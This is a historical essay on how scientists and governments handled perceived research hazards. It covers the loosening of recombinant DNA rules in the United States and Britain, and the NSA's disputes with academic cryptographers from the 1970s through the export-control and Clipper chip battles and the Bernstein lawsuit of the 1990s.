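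NIH designed the third test, the only one of the three that tried to create the feared hazard. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the agency, chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in newborn hamsters. Even a slight infection leaves antibodies in a mouse's blood, so the animals were sensitive detectors. The experiment resembled the one Paul Berg had given up in 1971, except that the hosts at risk were mice rather than people. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory, and NIH used one at Fort Detrick in Frederick, Maryland. A Frederick resident sued to stop the experiment, but in early 1978 a federal judge refused to block it.

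The team published its main results in March 1979:

1. The researchers put the virus's genes into a plasmid, and the plasmid into weakened K-12 bacteria. They fed live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of these mice became infected.
2. They then put the genes into a phage. Phages with one copy of the viral DNA, which the researchers had cut open in order to splice it, did not infect mice either.
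3. Phages with two copies joined end to end did infect mice when the researchers injected them. A cell can recover a complete virus from a double copy, because the join contains the stretch that is broken in a single one.
4. Even so, splicing the virus into *E. coli* or its phages made it many orders of magnitude less infectious than the natural virus.

Two biologists, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, replied in *Nature* in December 1979 that officials and reporters had presented the findings as wholly reassuring, although in some cases spliced viral DNA had infected animals. This meant that a new route of infection existed under some conditions. They also doubted that the experiments had covered all the risks, because polyoma was only one virus and the study could not show what would happen if bacteria in a person's gut made a hormone or a toxin.

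They were right that the press had oversimplified, but the comparison with the natural virus still supports Rowe and Martin. Laboratories had been growing tumour viruses for years under looser rules than those that now applied to pieces of them. If splicing made such a virus far less infectious, the guidelines were stricter on the less dangerous material. However, the study can't have persuaded Congress to drop the bills, because its results appeared about five months after the last bill died.

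Susan Wright, who had started the dispute over gene splicing at the University of Michigan and later became a historian of it, focused on this gap between politics and evidence. In a 1986 article, *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?*, she studied the meetings where experts had formed their consensus. At one of them, in Bethesda in 1976, a participant argued for concentrating on epidemics because the public feared them, and admitted that this was "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright thought that scientists had gradually replaced a broad question about many possible harms with a narrow one that they could answer reassuringly. She believed that much uncertainty remained and that officials loosened the rules largely because researchers and a growing industry wanted them to.

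Her evidence supports the claim about how the consensus formed and explains why it formed so fast, but it does not show that the consensus was false. People can agree for political reasons on something that turns out to be true. The test was what happened when biologists did the experiments in ordinary laboratories.

### Loosening the rules

NIH had already begun to revise its guidelines while Congress was debating whether to make them law. An environmental lobbyist accused the agency of softening the standards before a statute could fix them in place. King said that there was "only one way these restrictions are going, and that's down". An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals were older than the bills. King was correct about the direction:

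- In January 1979, new guidelines exempted several classes of experiments and lowered the precautions for many others. The secretary had insisted on a more varied advisory committee, so NIH enlarged it to include more members from outside science.
- In January 1980, NIH moved most work with K-12 to P1, the level of ordinary good practice.
- In 1981, it exempted most K-12 experiments altogether.
- In April 1982, it rejected a proposal from Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, to make the guidelines voluntary. It simplified them again instead, and left most of the remaining oversight to the institutions.

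By 1981 Janet Mertz could probably have done the experiment she abandoned ten years earlier with no special precautions. But a scientist who ignored the funding condition could still face penalties. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approvals he needed. He had to resign as department chairman, and several of his grants were cut short. For three years he also had to attach the report of the investigation to his applications for federal money.

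LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee had delayed the research by two or three years at most. He blamed the rules of 1976 less than the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, which made every proposal to relax them look like a breach. His figure is an average, and an informed guess from someone who admired the process. Baltimore might have put the delay higher, and companies never subject to the guidelines might have put it at zero.

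### What local rules did to the Boston industry

Cambridge's rules did not deter every company. In 1980 Biogen, a young biotechnology company based in Geneva, was looking for a site for an American laboratory. One of its founders, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, had already taken an attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a British government laboratory because he feared delays in Cambridge, and an investor warned the company to look elsewhere. But Biogen's scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers worried more about the neighbouring cities, which had no rules, than about Cambridge. The head of finance explained that in Cambridge the battle "has been fought", while there was uncertainty in the communities around it.

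Biogen helped to revive the ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed in 1978. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. In return, it asked for a permit that the city would not reopen for debate every year. The revised ordinance passed in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, learned the same lesson after trying to open elsewhere. Its founder, the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, proposed a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville in 1980 and offered to swallow anything it made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and an alderman asked how they were supposed to feel if scientists had been frightened only five years earlier. The company gave up on Somerville, met more protests in Boston, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Its chief executive remembered Vellucci saying privately that he would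 "roast" the company at the hearing but wanted its jobs and taxes.

Scheffler argues that local rules became an asset to the industry. Banks financing laboratories wanted proof that no public outcry would stop construction, and a city permit gave them that proof. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, later offered towns a model ordinance based largely on Cambridge's, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of this kind. But the universities drew companies to Cambridge in any case, and California's industry grew quickly in places with light rules or none. Even so, Cambridge's strict ordinance did not drive laboratories out of the city, though its opponents had feared it would, and the region now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

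### Britain's legal controls

Britain put gene splicing under a statute, the step American biologists had feared. In 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, whose members included scientists, representatives of the public and, unlike the American committee, trade unionists representing laboratory workers. From August 1978, regulations under Britain's general workplace safety law required anyone planning such experiments, in companies as well as universities, to notify the group and the safety inspectorate.

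The result looked much like the American one. British officials were stricter for a couple of years, then relaxed the precautions from about 1979 as scientists' fears faded and worries about foreign competition grew. The legal duty to notify remained and, in updated form, still exists. British scientists kept doing important work under it, and Gilbert's trip shows that an American could find it easier to do a restricted experiment in Britain. This does not show that Kennedy's bill would have worked, because British ministers added gene splicing to an existing safety system and did not create a commission to license it. But it is evidence against the claim that legal force in itself would cripple the research or freeze the rules.

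### Watson against Berg and Singer

James Watson had signed the call for a moratorium, but by 1977 he thought the whole alarm had been a blunder, and he titled his report that year as director of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory *A Massive Miscalculation*. Berg and Singer defended the alarm in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995). They could not have known in 1974 what they knew in 1995, and they thought that scientists had gained from "prudent actions in the face of uncertainty".

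The two sides ended up agreeing on the hazard test. Berg and Singer accepted that those who had seen no risk were right, and that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The best evidence dates from after 1982, when most of the precautions had gone. If the guidelines had been keeping people safe, accidents should have followed when they were relaxed. High-school students now do some of these experiments in class. This evidence supports Watson only on ordinary work, though. Rules on splicing the most dangerous toxins and microbes remained stricter, so the safety record of that work doesn't show whether it would be safe without precautions.

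Berg and Singer's account does less well on the adoption test. They suggest that scientists' openness helped them avoid a restrictive national law, but the same openness had caused the demand for one. Singer acknowledged this in her 1977 talk, conceding that colleagues who had predicted an irrational public reaction "were correct" and explaining that other considerations had outweighed their advice. Watson could fairly say that without the 1974 letter there might have been no Kennedy bill to defeat. But companies were about to start making drugs with the technique, and without the letter the public would probably have heard of it from them, with no rules in place and less reason to trust the scientists.

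The effect on research doesn't strongly support either side. Handler predicted that a law would shatter science, but Congress never passed it. The limits that did take effect slowed some laboratories and drove some experiments elsewhere. By Walters's account, the field lost two or three years. That mattered in a field that would soon produce insulin and vaccines, but it was far less than the ruin that opponents of legislation had described.

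The later history of the rules mostly supports Berg and Singer, who praised the guidelines for allowing "timely relaxation". On the whole, the rules did shrink as knowledge grew, which Watson had doubted would happen. But Walters recalls that at the start of 1979 Singer herself was complaining that NIH was loosening them too slowly and turning into a "ponderous" regulator, which Berg and Singer's article leaves out. Cambridge's ordinance, which Harvard had spent two years trying to override, outlasted most of the federal rules it was based on.

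## Cryptographers and government review of their papers, 1975 to 1985

In 1977, while Congress argued over gene splicing, university researchers who designed codes learned that publishing their work might be a crime. In the United States, designing codes had mostly been the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of secret lectures for NSA recruits, put the end of the agency's near-monopoly at about 1970. By then banks and other businesses were sending data between computers and wanted to protect it. Academics took up the problem, mostly with government grants.

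### Public-key cryptography and the agency's fears

Until the mid-1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key, the number that controls the scrambling, and somebody had to deliver it safely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of giving each person two related keys, so that strangers could write to each other securely without meeting first. Anyone can use a person's published key to scramble a message to them, but only the key that person keeps secret can unscramble it.

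Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical method of public-key cryptography in 1977. A computer can quickly find two prime numbers of about fifty digits each and multiply them, but nobody knew how to work back from the product to the primes in a reasonable time. The product goes into the public key, and the key's owner keeps the primes secret. After *Scientific American* described the system that August, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

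Hellman remembered the NSA as "apoplectic" about his paper with Diffie. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), whose account in Stanford's alumni magazine draws on a declassified internal history, the agency regarded their technique as classified, although the two men had invented it without seeing any secret material. Officials described two main worries to the House Committee on Government Operations (*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, 1980). Foreign governments might learn from published work that their codes were weak and switch to ones the NSA could not read. Academics might also stumble on principles that protected American messages and publish them. A single paper could do damage for a long time because code machines stay in use for decades. In 1982 the government still used some equipment from soon after the Second World War.

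Boak thought the first danger was much more likely. He found public-key cryptography slow and open to impostors, and he told recruits that the agency was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future". Public-key cryptography now secures most encrypted traffic on the internet. If NSA specialists could not tell which discovery would matter, a system for picking out dangerous papers before publication would be hard to run.

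### The length of a key

The first public quarrel was about a code the government had chosen. In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards asked for a standard method of encrypting unclassified federal data. It picked IBM's method, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977. A DES key is 56 zeros and ones, or bits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. Anyone who can try them all can read the message, and each extra bit doubles the work.

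Diffie and Hellman argued that a 56-bit key was too short. In June 1977 they published a design for a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would try every possible key in about 20 hours, at an estimated cost of $20 million. An intelligence agency could easily afford that, though a business rival could not.

Most experts at a workshop in August 1976 had been less worried. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) records that Bureau officials estimated it would take 17,000 years to try all the keys on their existing computers. The majority thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, but would take two to ten years to build and at least six months more to try every key. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

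Critics suspected that the NSA had shortened the DES key so it could read encrypted messages. The Senate committee found that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. In January 1979 the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, called the charge of weakening DES "totally false". The declassified history shows his denial was misleading at best. The NSA had wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and settled with IBM on 56. Removing those eight bits reduced the work of searching all the keys by a factor of 256.

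The other half of the suspicion, that the NSA had planted a hidden flaw, looks wrong. Boak had no reason to reassure his secret audience, and he told them that the agency still knew no way to break DES except by trying every key. When asked whether the agency could do that, his ready answer was "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you."

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Diffie and Hellman had been right that such a machine was practical. At the same rate, it would have found a key of 48 bits, the length the NSA had wanted, in about 13 minutes, and one of the original 64 bits in about 20 months. The scientists who told the Senate committee that DES would be safe for five to ten years may also have been right, at least about attackers other than governments, but the government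 went on endorsing DES for much longer than that.

### Meyer's letter

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that published Hellman's papers. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking the arms export rules, which covered code equipment and related technical data. Without naming Hellman, he listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," he wrote. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

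MIT's lawyers advised Rivest to stop mailing out his paper, and he did. Hellman, who was due to speak at an IEEE symposium at Cornell in October, wrote to Stanford's counsel, John Schwartz. Hellman admitted that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now needed codes too, and that leaving them with poor ones was itself a threat to national security. He added that he had tried to avoid the NSA's areas of work, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid.

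Three days before the symposium, Schwartz advised that publishing was legal. The rules on classified information did not seem to him to cover unclassified research like Hellman's. A public talk might conceivably count as an arms export, but a prosecution might well fail under the First Amendment. Schwartz told him informally that if Hellman lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you."

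Schwartz also advised against letting two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work, because the university would find it harder to justify paying the students' legal bills. Merkle and Pohlig wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action, and Rivest resumed his mailings.

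In May 1978 the Justice Department agreed with the researchers, advising the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. It thought that a narrower system of review before publication might be lawful if it had clear guidelines and procedural safeguards. The administration kept this opinion to itself until a House subcommittee published it in 1980, so for almost two years cryptographers worried about a rule that the department thought largely unenforceable against them. Inman disagreed with the opinion, and told the subcommittee that people "hire lawyers to give you opinions that will support the positions you have taken".

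### The secrecy orders of 1978

On 21 April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a device he had invented to protect computer data. The university's research foundation had applied for a patent six months earlier, and the Patent Office issued the order at the NSA's request. Davida could discuss the invention only with federal agents. The order gave no reason and no end date.

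The order was almost impossible to obey. Davida first heard of it by telephone, with several students in his office who could not help overhearing. He was supposed to give the government the names of people he had sent his technical report to, but the department's secretary might have sent it to anyone who asked. He worried about having to prove that he had not leaked his own work. His chancellor protested, newspapers across the country picked up the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June.

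At about the same time, three inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, received a secrecy order on a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio calls. Nicolai accused the NSA of planning "to limit the privacy of the American people". The order lasted until October, and the inventors received their patent in 1980.

Inman blamed the Davida order on middle managers, who had not noticed that the material was already in print. He took responsibility for the Nicolai order. His reviewers had disagreed about the scrambler, and he thought that in doubtful cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". Here, unusually, the regulator used the prudence framing. Inman added that the publicity had greatly improved the scrambler's sales prospects.

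Inman also defended the Davida order by saying that none would have been considered if Davida had simply published in a journal. This was an odd defence of the policy, because if the device was dangerous, a journal article would have spread it faster than a patent. He did change the procedure so that a board of senior staff had to agree to any new order. By March 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

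### The dispute over grants

The NSA had also been trying to influence who received research money. In April 1977 Boak and a colleague visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the academic work on codes, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of the whole field. NSF officials replied that they had looked for such a directive two years earlier and found none. One of the visitors said the NSA would have to get a law passed. The NSF still agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for technical comment.

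This gave the agency less power than its critics imagined. It had approved the grant that Rivest used in developing the MIT system because he had worded his proposal so generally that reviewers "did not spot the threat", according to the internal history.

In August 1980 the NSF telephoned Adleman to say that it would not fund part of his next project, citing an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called to offer NSA money for it. Adleman refused because he had applied to the NSF and feared that the NSA would classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. "It's a very frightening collusion between agencies," he told *Science*. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

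The NSF gave way in December and funded the work itself, with a new condition. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), Adleman had to show the foundation any result that might need classifying and delay publication for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT refused the same wording for Rivest's grant because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and it saw no reason to wait for permission. After months of negotiation, Rivest got his grant in September 1981 on terms that satisfied both sides.

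### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Carter administration was more interested in loosening the Pentagon's controls, and the NSA's history calls the bill "dead on arrival". Inman then turned to the universities. In October 1978 he gave the first press interview by an NSA director, to *Science*, and three months later he warned in a public speech that uncontrolled publication about codes posed "serious dangers to our broad national interests".

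The American Council on Education, which represents universities, responded by setting up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists chosen by their professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. Davida was also a member, and the chairman, Werner Baum, had been his chancellor when the secrecy order arrived.

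Schwartz asked the group to accept provisionally and on faith that published research could harm national security, since the evidence was secret. None of the members sought clearance to see it. In May 1980 they voted seven to one to consider some system of restraint on publication, leaving open whether they would recommend it. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew any cryptology and compared the group to biologists asked to judge research in physics.

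The members rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge the need for it. Early in 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial instead:

1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and announce which subjects it wanted to see.
2. Authors of papers on those subjects would send a copy to the agency when they submitted to a journal.
3. The agency would reply promptly, explaining as far as it could any cut, change or delay that it wanted.
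4. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. Authors and journals remained free to ignore the agency's request, and did not have to take part at all.

Only Davida dissented. He argued that nobody could separate basic research on codes from its applications, because a programmer could turn a theoretical procedure into a working machine almost overnight. He expected a voluntary system to lead to a compulsory one, and he expected the NSA to cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He wrote that the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

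The societies' support was lukewarm. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to send in their papers but did not check whether they had. The American Mathematical Society publicised the agency's requests without endorsing them. An NSF advisory panel called the scheme "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to damage American research.

By 1982 the NSA had received about 46 papers. It objected to two, and the authors settled both cases amicably. Agency officials remained dissatisfied because an author could publish while they were still reading the paper, and they feared that a "blockbuster" would slip through. The review continued for about a decade. Inman recalled that it then "fell apart" as the uses of codes multiplied.

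In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983), the mathematician Susan Landau compared the agreement to the federal gene-splicing rules of 1976. She saw it as the moment when her field lost its freedom from government control. But a biologist who broke the gene-splicing rules could lose a grant, while a cryptographer who ignored the NSA faced no penalty.

### Whose fears came true

Decades later Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage had been less than he feared because foreign governments and companies had been slow to adopt the new codes: "You had a supply but no demand for it." This is strong evidence on the hazard test because Inman had argued for control. It is not conclusive, since the records that could confirm it are secret. In 1980 he had told Congress that a closed committee had seen documented cases in which American publications caused the country to lose intelligence.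 His reasoning in 1979 was sound within its limits, but he overestimated how soon anyone would act on the papers.

Hellman had warned of the opposite danger, that civilian computers would be left unprotected. There was some evidence for this at the time. Landau reported that the Soviet Union had bought record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973 with the help of information from tapped calls to the Department of Agriculture. Inman came to agree with Hellman, and cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. He said that if he had the decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could get good codes into use.

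Hellman has judged himself more harshly than this record warrants. He has said that during the dispute he stopped asking what was right and followed his ego, because he thought he would never have more influence on society. He was right about the danger, but he thought he had not taken enough care to consider that he might be wrong.

Inman never got the law he wanted. Davida's prediction that voluntary review would become compulsory was wrong for cryptography papers, though not unreasonable. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, suggested that researchers in other fields, including computing, should accept similar review.

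Researchers had also predicted that controls would discourage work on codes. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, also framed the issue as one of competition and forecast that American industry would lose some of its lead if policy did not change. Landau found no sign of a retreat. Cryptology proposals to the NSF rose by ten percent after the agreement, as did proposals in the rest of theoretical computer science, though she thought two years was too short a period to judge. Little can be inferred from these numbers about what Inman's bill would have done, because researchers could ignore the scheme they faced. The secrecy orders were mandatory, lasted for months and burdened the people who received them.

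### The Academy's report and the 1985 directive

By 1982 the argument had spread well beyond cryptography. In 1980 the Commerce Department made the American Vacuum Society withdraw its invitations to Soviet and East European scientists for a conference on a new kind of computer memory. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons, and some wanted to control what universities published.

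In September 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, reported that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but that very little of it came from universities or open publication. The panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying the rare work that needed secrecy. It allowed limited controls in a few narrow areas in between.

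Wallerstein, who wrote the history of the cryptographers' bargain for the panel, doubted that it would work in those areas, although it was an obvious model for them. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency reading the papers understood them and seldom found one that worried it. Officials in other fields would have far more to read and much less idea of what to look for.

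On 21 September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, such research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, the government should classify it. Agencies may not otherwise restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it. George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

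The protection the researchers had won outlasted the NSA's review scheme, which ended within a decade. But it made an exception for statutes, and this was a large exception for cryptographers because the arms export law still applied to codes. They went to court over that law in the 1990s.

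## Cryptographers against export controls and key escrow, 1991 to 2000

In the early 1990s anyone could write, sell and use encryption software inside the United States. Exporting it required a State Department licence, under the same laws that controlled rocket launchers and nuclear weapons, as Matt Blaze recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

### Software as a munition

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why the State Department's rules for munitions were so much harder on business than the Commerce Department's rules for "dual-use" goods, such as vehicles and copying machines, which both armies and civilians buy. State Department officials had to approve each export separately, for a named customer, which could take weeks or months. Software companies that sold through dealers often didn't know who their customers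 were. Commerce officials could consider whether foreigners could get the same thing elsewhere, but the munitions law made no allowance for whether a ban would stop the buyer from getting strong encryption.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed that products using two of the company's methods would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, 65,536 times fewer than the 56-bit key of the government's standard, DES. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could try them all in about a month. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using some 250 workstations, and the machine that cracked DES in 1998 would have needed about three seconds.

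Even weak encryption could hamper the NSA if enough people used it, because the agency's equipment had only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message was worth recording and could not do so with scrambled text. But the 40-bit export limit weakened security inside the United States, where no law restricted encryption. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker.

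Posting an encryption program on a website could also count as an export. The Commerce Department took over most encryption licensing at the end of 1996, and its rules covered posting to any site that people outside the country could reach, unless the person posting took precautions to keep them out. The rules exempted other software that was publicly available or came from fundamental research, but not encryption software, so the freedom that President Reagan's 1985 directive had given to university science did not extend to a cryptographer's own code.

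### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a non-binding statement to an anti-terrorism bill, calling on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could get the plain text of messages when the law allowed. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, feared that a binding law would follow. That June he gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with keys far longer than the export rules permitted. In the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* (1996), he swore that he had wanted to "inoculate the body politic".

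One of Zimmermann's friends posted the program to a service used by peace activists around the world. Another put it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request, according to his *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001). The program soon spread abroad. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years and once questioned him at an airport without his lawyer. On 11 January 1996 the prosecutor, William Keane, closed the case. He gave no reason but stressed that the law had not changed, The Irish Times reported in *Zimmermann case dropped*.

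Diffie and Landau suspect that a book helped end the investigation. In January 1995 MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that it could publish PGP's source code in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The department never answered, and the press published the book in March. A prosecutor would have had to explain why posting the program was a crime when anyone could buy the same text for $55. Officials had already told Philip Karn, an engineer, that a printed book of encryption code could be exported but a floppy disk with essentially the same code could not.

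The government may nevertheless have been right about Zimmermann's intentions. His lawyer maintained that he had never intentionally exported the program. Zimmermann (2021) wrote in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that he had wanted it to spread worldwide, especially where people needed protection from their own governments, but couldn't admit this during the investigation because it would have helped prove intent. He also describes human rights workers in Guatemala and the Balkans who relied on PGP. He acknowledged in an interview for eWeek's *A New Era for PGP* that criminals and terrorists used it too.

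### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, a microchip called Clipper. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on 16 April, warned that encryption could help "terrorists, drug dealers, and other criminals" and presented Clipper as a way to protect privacy without helping them.

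Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of an encryption key so that the government can obtain it. It worked in this way:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key, split the key into two halves, and lodged each half with a different government agency. Neither half was of any use alone.
2. When two people began a call, their chips agreed on a fresh key for that conversation.
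3. Each chip then sent a short block of data containing the chip's serial number and the conversation's key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap recorded the call and this block, and read the serial number.
5. They took proof of their authority to the two agencies, collected the halves and put them together. They could then unlock the conversation's key and listen.

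Clipper's encryption itself was strong. It used a secret NSA method called Skipjack, with an 80-bit key, 24 bits longer than a DES key. A panel of outside experts led by the Georgetown computer scientist Dorothy Denning estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to what breaking DES cost at the time. This follows if the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, because each halving offsets one extra bit.

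Denning supported escrow as a fair balance between privacy and the good of society, but most of her colleagues did not. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments and received 320, of which two were favourable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption. In January 1994 more than three dozen cryptographers and privacy advocates, including Diffie, Hellman, Rivest and Zimmermann, urged President Clinton to abandon the plan. Diffie had pointed out that the great advantage of public-key cryptography was that people no longer had to trust a third party with their keys, which escrow would again require them to do. Others doubted that criminals would buy a telephone that the government had announced it could tap.

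Few companies wanted Clipper either. Apple, IBM, Microsoft and AT&T itself joined a coalition that wrote to Clinton to raise concerns about it. The scheme was voluntary, but the White House would not rule out legal limits on stronger encryption later. The government also planned to buy thousands of the devices, which critics saw as an attempt to rig the market.

Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994) tried to find common ground in *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*. Their panel, convened by the main American computing society, included Denning, Diffie, an NSA official and a Justice Department prosecutor. They agreed that the country needed strong cryptography but reached no conclusion on Clipper. They disagreed partly about the drawbacks of each policy, but more about how to weigh protection from criminals against protection from eavesdroppers, including the government. In February 1994 the government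 adopted Clipper as a voluntary federal standard.

That spring Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a related device that the NSA had lent him. The chip was meant to ensure that users sent the block of data the police needed, but he found that it checked the block so weakly that someone could make it accept a false one with modest effort. The user would then have Skipjack's full strength while the government's copy of the key was useless. The *New York Times* put his discovery at the top of its front page. The government replied, through NIST (1994), that "the government's basic design objective for key escrow technology was met".

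Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the final blow to Clipper, but Blaze thinks he only hastened its end. A growing store of users' keys would have been a tempting target for spies. Clipper also required a special chip when software could encrypt at almost no cost, and AT&T's version sold for more than $1,000. No other company released a full product based on it.

Officials had more success with a related 1994 law, in which Congress required telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. Privacy groups won an exception for encryption, so a company did not have to decrypt its customers' messages if it did not hold the keys.

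### The National Research Council's report of 1996

Congress had also asked for an independent study, and the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* in May 1996. Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, chaired the sixteen-member committee. Thirteen members received secret briefings, unlike the university group that negotiated with the NSA in 1980. Those thirteen concluded that the secret material was not essential to the main questions and that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without it.

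The committee judged that, on balance, the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Its main recommendations were:

- No law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States.
- The government should relax export controls progressively but keep some of them. Products using 56-bit DES should be easy to export.
- The government should try out escrow for its own needs but should not aggressively promote it to the public, because nobody had enough experience with it.
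- Congress should consider making it a crime to use encryption in committing another crime.
- Police and intelligence agencies should get help in adapting to a world with more encryption.

A group that had seen the government's evidence accepted that encryption would make investigators' work harder, and still advised against the government's main remedy. Its report weakened the argument that critics would change their minds if they knew the secret evidence, but it did not support cryptographers who wanted the export controls abolished.

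### Bernstein's and Junger's lawsuits

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle to make a point about the export rules. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly, and Snuffle showed how to turn any such function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed an arms licence to publish the program, his instructions in English or even his academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that the paper needed no licence.

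Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing rules violated the First Amendment. When the Commerce Department took over licensing with similar rules, she struck those down too. On 6 May 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

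Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that American courts distrust most. Courts allow such a scheme only with strict safeguards, and the export rules had almost none. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national security or foreign policy grounds. They had ninety days to decide, but no deadline once they referred a case to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software was not expressive.

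The government had argued that source code was different from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a machine directly. Judge Thomas Nelson agreed in his dissent. He accepted that Bernstein used code to communicate, but thought most people got encryption programs to keep their messages secret, not to read the code. Nelson would have let Bernstein claim that the rules violated his own rights, but would not have struck them down for everyone. He had a point about most exports, but Fletcher answered that the government could not justify restraining scientists' speech by pointing to what a computer might do with it.

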